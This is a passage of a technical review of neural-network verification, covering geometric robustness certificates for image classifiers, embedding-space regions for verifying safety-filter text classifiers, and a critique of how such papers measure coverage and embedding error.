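DeepG finds the upper line in the same way and repeats the process for every pixel. Because steps 2 and 3 account for all angles, the final region contains every rotated image, including those at angles DeepG never sampled.

A plain interval for this pixel would have to cover 0.44 to 0.98 at every angle. The verifier would then have to consider images in which one pixel has its value for a turn of 5 degrees and its neighbour has its value for a turn of 40 degrees. The lines rule out many of these mixtures because they tie each pixel to the angle. Semantify-NN and the faster tool FGV instead bound each sine, cosine and other operation separately. According to *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), this often gives loose bounds.

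### Faster certificates for rotation and translation

Cohen and colleagues' tool, Super-DeepG, computes the same kind of lines much faster. DeepG uses an optimisation program to find the first line for each pixel. The best line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise it could move closer to the curve, so Super-DeepG tries each sample in turn, uses a formula to find the best slope and keeps the best line. A graphics processor can do this for all the pixels at once.

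In the comparison below, both tools certified the same percentage of images. Each test used 100 images.

| Images | Transformation | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Rotation up to 30° either way | 98% | 98% | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Translation up to 1 pixel in each direction | 99% | 98% | 460.93 | 1.34 |
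| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Rotation up to 10° either way | 74% | 65% | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |

Part of the speed-up comes from the hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. But speed also improves the certificates, since a faster tool can divide the range of angles into smaller pieces, where straight lines fit better. For rotations up to 30 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 86 per cent of the digits with pieces of 6 degrees and 98 per cent with pieces of 1 degree, which was every digit the network classified correctly. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) instead fits several line segments to each pixel. This certified 91 per cent with pieces of 6 degrees, but took far longer.

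Training also affects these results. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for FGV's interval bounds, FGV and Super-DeepG both certified about 63 per cent. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, which was not trained this way, FGV certified at most 23 per cent, however finely it divided the angles.

Larger images are still difficult. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18 per cent of images for rotations up to 5 degrees, using a network not specially trained for rotation. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) used smoothing to certify 30.4 per cent on the much larger ImageNet for rotations up to 30 degrees, but its guarantee is probabilistic and applies to a smoothed classifier.

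### When the list of edits is wrong

A certificate assumes that every edit on the list preserves the correct answer. Huang and colleagues took their synonyms from a large database of paraphrases and kept only those with the same part of speech. One resulting edit changes "fails loudly in execution" to "fails aloud in execution", which has a different meaning and is barely idiomatic. Their network changed its label from negative to positive, which counted as a failure in the test. Typos can also produce real words, as when "choose your reaction" becomes "choose tour reaction".

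Repeated substitutions make this much worse. Jia and colleagues considered treating all words connected by a chain of substitutes as identical, which would have made robustness automatic. But one such group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore allowed each word to be replaced only once.

The list can also be too short. Casadio and colleagues give "Are you a Robot?" and "Am i texting to a real human?" as two ways of asking a chatbot the same question. Replacing single words with synonyms can't turn the first into the second, so a certificate for the first doesn't cover the second, even though a law on disclosure would apply to both. Adding rules for changing the word order or the whole phrasing would cover more questions, but each new rule could also produce questions with a different meaning.

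For images, the list describes edits to a stored picture, which don't quite match the changes a camera would record. Cohen and colleagues want to verify networks that detect runways for landing aircraft. Rotating and scaling a photograph imitates some of the aircraft's movement, but it cannot show the runway from a new angle or add fog. Developers would need a formula for each such effect, or a model that has learned it from data.

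## Building embedding-space regions from paraphrases

A language model can reword a question far more freely than a table of synonyms allows, but nobody can list in advance everything it might write. Casadio and colleagues (2025) therefore generate a sample of variants of a sentence, embed them and enclose the resulting vectors in a region they call a *semantic subspace*. A verifier then checks whether a small classifier gives every vector in the region the right class.

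A semantic subspace is only certain to contain the sampled variants. But the edits can be of any kind, and the verifier only has to analyse the classifier after the encoder.

### From a sentence to a box

Casadio and colleagues edit sentences at three levels. Character edits imitate typing errors by inserting, deleting, doubling or swapping a character, or by replacing it with its neighbour on the keyboard, as when "robot" becomes "ronot". Word edits delete or repeat a word, change the word order, alter a verb's tense or number, or add or remove a negation. For whole sentences, they use Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 trained to rewrite sentences, and the chatbot Vicuna, which they ask to rephrase each sentence five times.

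Not every edit suits every dataset. Adding a negation turns "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee", so negation was left out for medical questions.

Take the sentence "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" The six kinds of word edit give six variants, such as "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?", and Sentence-BERT maps the original and the variants to seven vectors. If xᵢⱼ is the jth coordinate of the ith vector, the hyper-rectangle, or box, has these bounds in dimension j:

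[minᵢ xᵢⱼ, maxᵢ xᵢⱼ].

If the seven values of the first coordinate range from −0.12 to 0.03, for instance, those are the box's bounds in the first dimension. The ε-cube is also a box, but it is centred on one embedding and every side has length 2ε. Casadio and colleagues call such cubes *geometric subspaces* because their construction uses no information about meaning.

### Boxes, zonotopes and convex hulls

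Boxes aligned with the coordinate axes often fit badly. Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates and a sentence's variants were at (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The box around them has an area of 9, but the points lie along a diagonal, so two of its corners are empty. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives a box 4.24 long and 1.41 wide, with an area of 6. An unrelated sentence at (2.5, 0.5) would lie inside the original box but outside the rotated one.

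Casadio and colleagues choose a good rotation in 30 dimensions using *singular value decomposition*, a standard calculation that finds the directions in which the data vary most. They rotate the data rather than the box, so the verifier still receives an ordinary lower and upper bound for each coordinate. A rotation fitted to only seven vectors would give a box with zero width in at least 23 of the 30 dimensions. The boxes they report have nonzero volume, so they must have fitted the rotation to a larger set of sentences.

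A *convex hull* is the smallest convex region that contains all the points. In the example, it is the diamond with the four variants as its corners. A *zonotope* is a centre c plus a combination of line segments:

c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₚgₚ, where each λ lies between −1 and 1.

With c = (1.5, 1.5), g₁ = (0.5, 1) and g₂ = (1, 0.5), this gives the same diamond. Zonotopes are always symmetric about their centre, so they usually fit less tightly than a hull.

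| Shape | Area in the example | Cost of construction, for m dimensions and p points or segments |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 9, or 6 after rotation | grows as m |
| Zonotope | 3 | grows as m × p |
| Convex hull | 3 | grows as p^(m/2) |

Casadio and colleagues rule out convex hulls because finding all the faces of a hull around p points in m dimensions takes on the order of p^(m/2) operations, which is about 10⁵³ for 3,400 sentences in 30 dimensions. But the hull of only seven points is easy to describe without finding its faces, as the set of the points' weighted averages, much as Huang and colleagues did for typos.

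A seven-point hull would be too precise. It has no volume in 30 dimensions, so the embedding of a new rewording would almost never lie exactly on it. Casadio and colleagues mention a similar problem with faster methods that approximate a hull from the inside, whose regions are so small that they contain almost no sentences. The region has to extend somewhat beyond the sampled points if the proof is to apply to other sentences.

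### Keeping other sentences out

A developer could also draw one large box around all the questions in a class, but it would probably contain unrelated sentences too. Casadio and colleagues remove them with a *shrinking* algorithm. For each unwanted sentence in the box, the algorithm finds the nearer of the box's two sides in each dimension and counts how many wanted sentences the box would lose if that side moved just past the unwanted one. It then moves the side that would lose the fewest wanted sentences.

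Suppose a box runs from 0 to 10 in both directions and an unwanted sentence lies at (9, 2). Moving the right side to just below 9 might exclude forty wanted questions, while raising the bottom to just above 2 might exclude only three, so the algorithm raises the bottom.

Each cut is as small as possible, so variants of the unwanted sentence may remain just inside the box's new side. If the network classifies them correctly, the box cannot pass verification, as Casadio and colleagues acknowledge.

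*Clustering* divides the class into groups of nearby embeddings and draws a box around each. They used the k-means algorithm, which needs the number of groups in advance, and tried values from 50 to 250. Unwanted sentences can still fall inside the smaller boxes, so they applied shrinking as well.

### The datasets and the two measures

Earlier work on verifying language classifiers mostly used film reviews and similar texts. Only one of the projects that Casadio and colleagues surveyed used data related to safety. For their own work, they chose two such datasets. R-U-A-Robot contains questions about whether a chatbot is human. The other is meant for chatbots that should avoid giving medical advice, and has 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 non-medical ones from Reddit forums such as r/AskDocs.

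They build boxes only for the class that should trigger a special response (questions about being human, or medical queries), because the other sentences have no shared meaning that a region could represent.

The classifier has 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, like those in safeNLP. After ordinary training, its test accuracy was 93.57 per cent on R-U-A-Robot and 94.49 per cent on the medical data.

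*Verifiability* is the percentage of regions for which the verifier completes a proof. For regions S₁ to Sₗ, it is

(v(S₁) + … + v(Sₗ)) / l,

where v(S) is 1 if the verifier proves that the network gives all of S the right class, and 0 otherwise. *Generalisability* is the percentage of a test set V of embedded sentences that falls inside at least one region:

|V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₗ)| / |V|.

If a verifier proves the required property for three of four regions, verifiability is 75 per cent. If 50 of 200 test sentences fall inside the four regions, generalisability is 25 per cent.

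### The trade-off between provable and useful regions

A cube with ε = 0.05 has sides of length 0.1, so its volume in 30 dimensions is 0.1³⁰ = 10⁻³⁰. With ε = 0.005, the sides are ten times shorter and the volume is 10⁻⁶⁰.

The table below shows results for the classifier after ordinary training. ERAN is an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, while Marabou is complete. The test sets contain 144,500 variants of the questions in R-U-A-Robot and 11,209 variants of the medical queries.

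| Dataset | Regions | Average volume | Verifiability, ERAN | Verifiability, Marabou | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 88.67% | not reported | 1.95% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Boxes from word edits | 1.28 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| R-U-A-Robot | One box for the class, shrunk | 7.55 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00% | not reported | 50.91% |
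| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 97.86% | not reported | 0.09% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 10⁻³⁰ | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical | Boxes from Polyjuice rewrites | 2.01 × 10⁻²⁸ | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Medical | One box for the class, shrunk | 2.60 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00% | not reported | 37.13% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless. On the medical data, they contained only 10 of the 11,209 test sentences. If a paper reported only verifiability, they would look like the best choice. Large regions contain more sentences but are hard to verify. Clustering didn't solve this, since ERAN verified at most 4.08 per cent of the clustered boxes.

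Boxes built from edited sentences did better than the ε = 0.05 cubes on both measures. On R-U-A-Robot, the word-edit boxes together fill about 6 parts in 10²³ of the box that encloses the whole training set, yet they contain nearly half of the test sentences. ERAN's low scores are partly due to its loose bounds, since Marabou verified more than six times as many of the same boxes.

Casadio and colleagues attribute the improvement over the cubes partly to shape, because the word-edit boxes and the cubes have similar average volumes. But similar averages are weak evidence that the boxes are similar in size to the cubes. Doubling every side of a 30-dimensional box multiplies its volume by 2³⁰, or about a billion, so a few large boxes can determine the average even if most are much smaller than the cubes. Smaller boxes would be easier to verify whatever their shape, so size could explain some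 of the improvement.

### What generalisability counts

The 47.67 per cent figure is for all the word-edit boxes, but Marabou verified only 11.69 per cent of them. The proofs may therefore cover far fewer than half of the test sentences.

In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues built each box from up to 16 variants of a sentence, including rewordings by Vicuna, and counted only the sentences inside verified boxes. On R-U-A-Robot, with ordinary training, Marabou verified 2.56 per cent of the boxes, and these contained 2.85 per cent of the test sentences. On the medical data, the figures were 58.71 and 58.82 per cent.

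The two measures are probably so close because of the choice of test sentences. The test sets have 44,013 and 15,530 sentences, exactly the numbers of variants the researchers generated to build the boxes. A box always contains the variants used to build it. If the test sets consist of those same variants, the percentage of test sentences inside verified boxes will roughly match the percentage of boxes verified, and will give little information about new sentences.

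The earlier test sets were much larger than the samples used to build the boxes, so they must include variants outside those samples. But every test sentence was an edited version of a training sentence. For R-U-A-Robot, the test set included only character and word edits, so the 47.67 per cent figure doesn't measure coverage of complete rewordings such as "Am i texting to a real human?"

Some test sentences may also repeat the ones used to build the boxes, because certain edits have only one possible result. For example, putting "Are you a robot?" into the past tense always gives "Were you a robot?"

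A rough calculation suggests why such repeats could matter. Suppose a box encloses n vectors, and a new variant's vector comes from the same distribution. In any one coordinate, each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest, so the new value falls outside the old range with probability 2/(n + 1). For seven vectors this is 1/4. If the 30 coordinates were independent, the new vector would fall within all 30 ranges with probability 0.75³⁰, or about 0.02 per cent. The coordinates are not in fact independent, and a variant can also fall into the box of a similar question. Even so, the gap between 0.02 and 47.67 per cent is large enough to make a test on genuinely new questions valuable.

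### Training inside the boxes

Ordinary training trains the network only on the embeddings of real sentences, but the verifier also checks the vectors between them. Adversarial training can search a whole region for the vectors on which the network performs worst and train it on those.

The usual search method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). It starts from a vector x and repeats the step

x ← proj(x + γ · sign(∇L(x))).

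Here L is the loss, and its gradient ∇L shows whether increasing each coordinate would raise or lower L. PGD moves every coordinate by γ in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies outside the region, "proj" moves it to the nearest point inside.

The standard version uses the same step size γ for every coordinate. This works in a cube, but in a box that is 0.2 wide in one dimension and 0.01 wide in another, a step of 0.02 is a tenth of the first width and twice the second. Casadio and colleagues therefore give each dimension its own step size.

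The next table shows Marabou's results for four kinds of training. *Data augmentation* means adding edited sentences to the ordinary training data, in this case word edits for R-U-A-Robot and Polyjuice rewrites for the medical queries.

| Training | R-U-A-Robot, boxes from word edits | Medical, boxes from Polyjuice rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.69% | 61.57% |
| Data augmentation | 11.30% | 38.22% |
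| Adversarial, in cubes with ε = 0.05 | 41.93% | 66.22% |
| Adversarial, in the boxes themselves | 45.12% | 82.24% |

Of all the kinds of semantic subspace, boxes built by doubling a character had the highest verifiability on both datasets, at 45.87 per cent on R-U-A-Robot and 83.48 per cent on the medical data. Test accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.57 to 92.37 per cent for the R-U-A-Robot network in the last row and from 94.49 to 93.49 per cent for the medical one.

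Data augmentation lowered verifiability for every set of boxes on the medical data. Results on R-U-A-Robot were mixed, and adding character edits raised verifiability slightly with Marabou as the verifier. Augmentation probably did poorly because it only adds more real sentences, while PGD also trains the network on points between their embeddings.

The results of Casadio and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that information about meaning plays the key role in successful training. On R-U-A-Robot, training in plain cubes produced most of the improvement. On the medical data, training in the Polyjuice boxes gave much better results with Marabou, but ERAN verified slightly more of those boxes after training in cubes (59.76 per cent) than after training in the boxes (57.36 per cent).

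Adversarial training also could not make up for regions that were too large. The single box for a whole class stayed at zero, and no set of clustered boxes exceeded 6 per cent.

The training did change how the classifier handled real sentences. In the experiment with Vicuna's rewordings, the R-U-A-Robot classifier recognised 71.86 per cent of the edited test questions about being human before adversarial training and 94.66 per cent afterwards. However, the share of its detections that were correct fell from 94.77 to 81.25 per cent. This drop is expected when only one class has boxes, because training pushes the network to assign more of the space to that class. Casadio and colleagues accept the false alarms as the safer kind of error.

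### Comparing verifiers, shapes and encoders

Casadio and colleagues compared four verifiers on the medical classifier trained inside the Polyjuice boxes.

| Verifier | Shape | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Rotated boxes | 88.41% |
| Marabou | Rotated boxes | 82.24% |
| ERAN | Rotated boxes | 57.36% |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 55.73% |
| CORA | Rotated boxes | 29.10% |

Two complete verifiers should agree if they have enough time, so α,β-CROWN's lead over Marabou probably comes from queries that Marabou didn't finish. The choice of verifier mattered more here than adversarial training, since ERAN failed on more than a third of the boxes that α,β-CROWN could prove.

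Zonotopes almost doubled CORA's score. A tighter region is easier to verify but also covers fewer vectors, and Casadio and colleagues did not report the zonotopes' generalisability. They expect that zonotopes would help Marabou and α,β-CROWN too, but neither tool supports them directly. The formula for a zonotope is linear in the λs, so a developer can work around this by adding a first layer that computes the vector from the λs and asking the verifier to consider every λ between −1 and 1. This is the same technique as using brightness and contrast as the inputs to an image network.

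Verifiability also depends on the encoder. With two larger encoders based on GPT models, it was at most 24.92 per cent on the medical data after adversarial training, compared with at least 70.61 per cent for Sentence-BERT. Casadio and colleagues connect this with the volume of the boxes, which was 52 to 55 orders of magnitude greater for the larger encoders. But volume also depends on an encoder's scale. Multiplying all 30 coordinates by 50 increases every volume by a factor of about 10⁵¹ without changing how the sentences are arranged. Comparing volumes between encoders therefore doesn't explain much unless their vectors have similar lengths.

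### ANTONIO and verified filters

Casadio and colleagues built ANTONIO, a tool that carries out these steps and lets users replace any part, such as the encoder or the editing method. They used it to create the safeNLP benchmark. They chose the benchmark's boxes at random, allowed 20 seconds for each, and trained its two classifiers adversarially inside such boxes, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024).

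In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues reported 433 proofs for α,β-CROWN, which amount to a verifiability of 40 per cent. All the other boxes contain counterexamples, so raising this figure would require different boxes or a different network rather than a better verifier.

The classifiers are intended as filters in front of chatbots that are too large to verify. For example, when a filter detects a user asking whether the chatbot is human, it can pass the question to a simple program with a fixed answer. Small trained classifiers are also much better at detecting such questions than a chatbot following instructions. Casadio and colleagues prompted Vicuna to give a set reply to the questions a filter should catch and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of those questions it caught with the share of its detections that were correct. Vicuna scored 54.81 per cent on R-U-A-Robot and 64.09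 per cent on the medical data, while the classifiers scored 93.44 and 94.23 per cent after ordinary training.

They suggest that a deployed filter should use both the verified boxes and the classifier. But the classifier is proven to catch any sentence whose embedding is inside a verified box, so checking those boxes too detects nothing more. Checking the boxes that failed verification could help, because the classifier may be wrong there.

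### Applying the method to guardrail classifiers

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) adapted the rotated boxes to *guardrail classifiers*, which screen a language model's prompts for harmful content. They trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built regions from 10,000 toxic texts.

Their regions lie in the network's last internal layer, just before the final step that produces a score. That step computes

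f(x) = σ(w · x + b),

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1 and always increases. The lowest score in a box therefore occurs where w · x is lowest. To find that point, take the lower bound of each coordinate with a positive weight and the upper bound of each coordinate with a negative weight.

Suppose w = (2, −1), b = 0, and the box runs from 0.5 to 1 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.6 in the second. The lowest value of w · x is 2 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4, which gives a score of about 0.60. If the classifier flags every score above 0.5, it flags every point in the box. This takes one short calculation even for Llama-3.1-8B, because the proof doesn't cover the billions of parameters that turn the prompt into x.

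Kezins and colleagues tried drawing one box around all the toxic texts and several around clusters, but every box failed verification. The single boxes were bound to fail because a region of any shape fails if it contains a misclassified text, and each classifier gave some of the toxic texts scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below its threshold.

Kezins and colleagues conclude that attacking a classifier with test prompts cannot replace verification, but they found these faults by running the classifiers on known texts. A convex hull would also have added little. The lowest value of a linear expression over a hull always occurs at one of its corners, so verifying the hull would be the same as testing each text used to build it.

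The boxes were built from 9,900 toxic texts and tested on another 100 toxic and 100 harmless ones. GPT-2's box contained 83 per cent of the new toxic texts, but its precision was only 56 per cent because many harmless texts also fell inside. Llama's box contained only 23 per cent of the new toxic texts, and clustering raised this to 28 per cent at most.

Kezins and colleagues attribute Llama's result to the larger model spreading its representations of harmful text more widely. The number of coordinates alone may explain much of the result. By the earlier calculation, a new text has a 2/9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 others in any one coordinate. If Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 coordinates were independent, the box would contain about 44 per cent of new texts. For the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 768 coordinates, the same calculation gives 86 per cent, close to the observed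 83.

As an alternative to boxes, Kezins and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians (multidimensional bell curves) to the toxic texts and calculated how much of it lies above the classifier's threshold. The result was 90 per cent for GPT-2, 80 for Llama and 55 for BERT. On the 100 new toxic texts, the classifiers caught 85, 100 and 86 per cent respectively. The calculation is exact for the fitted curves, but Llama scored lower than GPT-2 even though it caught every new text. This suggests that the curves describe the texts poorly.

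## Checking whether a verified region means what it should

When a text region passes verification, the classifier is guaranteed to give every vector in it the same label. The verifier can't check whether that label is right for the sentences in the region, because that depends on what the sentences mean. Casadio and colleagues warn that the specification is more likely to be wrong here than in many other areas of verification, and that papers on verifying language classifiers have largely ignored this problem.

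These regions rest on two assumptions. One is that the encoder places sentences with similar meanings close together and sentences with different meanings far apart. The other is that the edits and rewordings used to build a region never change a sentence's class. If either assumption fails, a proof can guarantee the wrong label.

The consequence of such a mistake depends on the label. If the label means "block this", the chatbot refuses some harmless requests, but if it means "this is safe", a dangerous request is certified as safe. This is one reason to build regions only for the sentences that a filter should catch.

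### What encoders treat as similar

Recent research gives good reason to doubt the assumption about encoders. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the similarity of two text embeddings mainly reflects the texts' topic and leaves out other information, such as negation. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) cites studies in which opposites such as "hot" and "cold" score as high on similarity as synonyms.

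*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with the sentence encoder SONAR. Two long sentences about grants are identical except that one says funding "may be available" and the other says it "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. Negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

This matters less for some classes than for others. "Pain when straightening knee" and "no pain when straightening knee" are both about medicine, so an encoder that responds to topic can still separate medical queries from the rest. But "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a liar?" differ by one word, and only the first requires the chatbot to disclose that it is a machine.

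### Asking people about the rewordings

To test the other assumption, Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to compare 290 edited sentences with their originals, 160 from R-U-A-Robot and 130 from the medical data. A hundred of the edits were Vicuna's rewordings, and the rest were rule-based changes to characters or words. The annotators rated grammar and similarity of meaning, and said whether the original label was still correct. Each cell below gives the two annotators' answers about the label.

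| Dataset | Edits | Label correct | Label wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | Rule-based | 88% / 85% | 1% / 5% | 11% / 10% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Vicuna | 78% / 70% | 20% / 24% | 2% / 6% |
| Medical | Rule-based | 90% / 97.5% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 2.5% |
| Medical | Vicuna | 88% / 74% | 4% / 0% | 8% / 26% |

Rule-based edits rarely changed the class, but Vicuna's rewordings of questions about being human changed it about a fifth of the time. The sample included only 50 of these rewordings, so the true rate could easily be 10 or 35 per cent.

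The two annotators often disagreed about which sentences had kept their label. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.29, where 1 would be perfect. Casadio and colleagues call this below satisfactory and partly blame the ambiguity of the R-U-A-Robot labels.

The intraclass correlation of 0.29 is hard to interpret, though. The annotators recorded "correct" as 1, "wrong" as 2 and "unsure" as 3, and the statistic treats these numbers as points on a scale, so "unsure" counts as further from "correct" than "wrong" does. The statistic also tends to be low when most answers are the same, as they were here. The percentage of sentences on which the annotators gave the same answer would have been more informative.

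Vicuna's mistakes follow some patterns. It replaces phrases one at a time until the result sounds absurd, so a question about dying in your sleep becomes one about "kicking the bucket while snoozing". It adds claims, such as a mention of low blood sugar in a question about headaches from not eating enough. It also takes idioms literally, changing "Where did my period go??" to "I seem to have misplaced my period." It even turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!"

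All of these are still recognisably medical, so a proof that covers them doesn't guarantee the wrong label. But they stretch the region towards sentences that nobody would type, which makes the region harder to verify for no benefit. Added claims would be a more serious problem for a classifier that had to judge how urgent a medical query was.

### Filtering by cosine similarity

Nobody can check tens of thousands of rewordings by hand, so Casadio and colleagues also tried an automatic filter. It uses *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors v and w:

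cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖).

The filter keeps a variant if its embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the original's embedding, which allows an angle of up to about 53 degrees. With Sentence-BERT, 67 per cent of Vicuna's rewordings of questions about being human passed, as did 99 per cent of the word edits.

This is partly circular, because the filter relies on the encoder whose reliability is in doubt. The filter keeps a faulty rewording if the encoder places it close to the original, and removes a correct rewording in slang if the encoder places it far away, which makes the region less likely to cover similar slang. The result also depends on the encoder. With the two larger GPT-based encoders, the filter passed 79 and 82 per cent of the same Vicuna rewordings.

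The filter removes the variants that stretch a box the most. It reduced the volume of the R-U-A-Robot boxes by a factor of about 750,000, which in 30 dimensions corresponds to shortening each side by about a third. After filtering and retraining, verifiability rose from 15.92 to 21.89 per cent on R-U-A-Robot and from 70.61 to 73.47 per cent on the medical data.

Casadio and colleagues take these gains as evidence that the filter makes regions more precise. But smaller boxes are usually easier to verify whether or not the removed sentences were faulty. A more direct test would be to run the filter on the 290 annotated pairs and count how many of the faulty ones it removes.

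One of the filter's results looks like a data error. Only about 12.5 per cent of word edits to R-U-A-Robot's other class passed, compared with 99 per cent of the same kinds of edits to the questions about being human. All three encoders gave nearly identical figures, so they are probably not the cause. Matching the edited sentences with the wrong originals could produce such a result.

A second automatic check, ROUGE-N, counts how many words or short word sequences two sentences share. Casadio and colleagues suggest, based on these scores, that the filter may remove rewordings that copy a long stretch of the original and then add invented content. But on the medical data, the filter removed only 8 per cent of Vicuna's rewordings, while the average score for three-word sequences fell from 0.471 to 0.131. Even if every removed sentence had had the maximum score of 1, the average could have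 fallen only to about 0.43. The two averages must therefore have been calculated differently, so comparing them gives little evidence of what the filter removed.

### Embedding error

*Embedding error* is the percentage of regions that contain the embedding of at least one sentence of the wrong class. If V is the set of embeddings of wrong-class test sentences, the embedding error of regions S₁ to Sₗ is

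(w(S₁) + … + w(Sₗ)) / l,

where w(S) is 1 if S contains any vector in V, and 0 otherwise. A region with fifty wrong sentences counts the same as a region with one.

Casadio and colleagues produced V by applying the same character edits, word edits and Vicuna rewordings to sentences from the other class. This gave 40,270 test sentences for R-U-A-Robot and 12,709 for the medical data. They write that embedding error was above zero in five of twelve experiments, but their table lists fourteen experiments, seven for each dataset. All five used R-U-A-Robot, and one tested the baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training. The table below shows the R-U-A-Robot results, with the number of verified boxes calculated from the verifiability percentages.

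| Encoder | Training | Verified boxes, out of 3,400 | Test questions inside verified boxes | Boxes with a wrong sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | Ordinary | about 87 | 2.85% | 1 |
| Sentence-BERT | Adversarial, no filter | about 541 | 19.00% | 1 |
| Sentence-BERT | Adversarial, filtered | about 744 | 21.65% | 3 |
| GPT, 1.3 billion parameters | Ordinary | about 12 | 0.29% | 0 |
| GPT, 1.3 billion parameters | Adversarial, filtered | about 383 | 12.80% | 2 |
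| GPT, 2.7 billion parameters | Ordinary | about 12 | 0.42% | 0 |
| GPT, 2.7 billion parameters | Adversarial, filtered | about 395 | 13.52% | 1 |

The highest reported embedding error is 3 in 3,400, or 0.09 per cent. Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem exists but is less severe than one might fear, and that a developer could in theory remove the few bad regions. On the medical data, embedding error was zero throughout, and the best classifier's verified boxes contained 70.6 per cent of the test queries.

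But the reported percentages seem to use the wrong denominator. The first and third rows of the table use the same boxes and test sentences and differ only in the classifier. Embedding error doesn't depend on the classifier, so the counts of bad boxes could differ only if they were limited to the boxes verified for each classifier. Dividing by the number of verified boxes gives about 0.4 per cent for the best classifier and 1.1 per cent for the baseline. These rates are still low, but they are several times higher than the published ones and very uncertain, because each row has only one to three bad boxes.

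The bad boxes contained more than a stray sentence at the edge. In the second row, one box contained 72 of the test sentences. Each original sentence had at most 16 variants, so that box held variants of at least five originals.

### "Are you a chump?"

One sentence that caused an error in the best classifier's boxes was "You a chump", an edited version of "Are you a chump?". R-U-A-Robot correctly labels the original as not being a question about whether the chatbot is human. The edit dropped a word without changing the class, so it did not cause the error.

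The same edit turns "Are you a robot?" into "You a robot". A box around the variants of that question has to include short, ungrammatical sentences beginning with "You a", and an encoder may well place "You a chump" among them. The insult could also be in the box because of the box's empty corners. Either way, the proof guarantees that the classifier will treat the insult as a question about being human. The chatbot would reply that it is a machine, which is odd but harmless.

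"Are you a liar" caused the same problem when it became "You a liar". A third example is less clear because the dataset places the original, which ends with "does that make you a computer or an actual human?", in the other class, although many people would say it asks the chatbot what it is. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may come from such labels. They also found "are robot you you a" in the other class, apparently because it is ungrammatical, even though word edits to a real question could easily produce something like it.

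### Why the measured error is so low

Verification removes most of the evidence of embedding error before anyone measures it. A box passes only if the classifier labels everything in it as a question about being human. An insult that the classifier correctly recognises is a counterexample, so a box containing one fails. A verified box can contain wrong-class sentences only if the classifier mislabels them. A low embedding error therefore partly reflects the classifier's accuracy on sentences much like its training data. To test the encoder, researchers would also need to count, before verification, the boxes that contain wrong-class sentences.

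Embedding error also misses the faulty rewordings that the annotators found. Casadio and colleagues present it as a test of both assumptions, but they compute it only on variants of sentences from the other class. When Vicuna turns a question about being human into small talk, the new sentence keeps the original label. The box is constructed to contain that sentence, so it raises generalisability instead of embedding error.

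Vicuna produced 12,223 rewordings of the 3,400 questions, or about 3.6 each. If 20 to 24 per cent changed class, as the annotators judged, and these mistakes were spread independently, roughly 55 to 63 per cent of the unfiltered boxes would contain at least one faulty rewording. The true figure is probably lower because mistakes tend to cluster on difficult sentences, and the filter removes some of them. Boxes with faulty rewordings may also fail verification more often. Even so, these numbers are hard to reconcile with an error rate below 0.1 per cent. Adversarial training makes the problem worse because it trains the classifier to give the wrong label to everything in a box with a faulty rewording.

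Adding test sentences can reveal more bad regions but can't make a bad region good, so the published embedding error figures are lower bounds. The medical test was also rather narrow, since only 1,137 of its 12,709 sentences were Vicuna rewordings, about one for each original, and the rest had minor edits to their characters or words.

The test sentences come from the same generators as the regions, so they can't be used to judge how well the regions cover questions that people write themselves. The problem is worse for the generalisability figures of 21.65 and 70.6 per cent, because their test questions appear to be the same variants used to build the boxes.

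Casadio and colleagues find it encouraging that their boxes contain many test sentences despite filling a minute share of the space. But in 30 dimensions, a box can fill a minute share of the space without being narrow. A word-edit box of average volume fills about 2 parts in 10²⁶ of the box that encloses the R-U-A-Robot training data. A box with the same proportions as that larger one would have this volume if it were 14 per cent as wide in each dimension. The share of the space that the boxes fill also doesn't show how many real questions they miss.

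The proof does not cover the encoder. Whether the guarantee applies to a new question depends on where the encoder places it, which the verifier does not check. Replacing or retraining the encoder also moves every embedding, so the developer would have to rebuild the boxes and verify them again.

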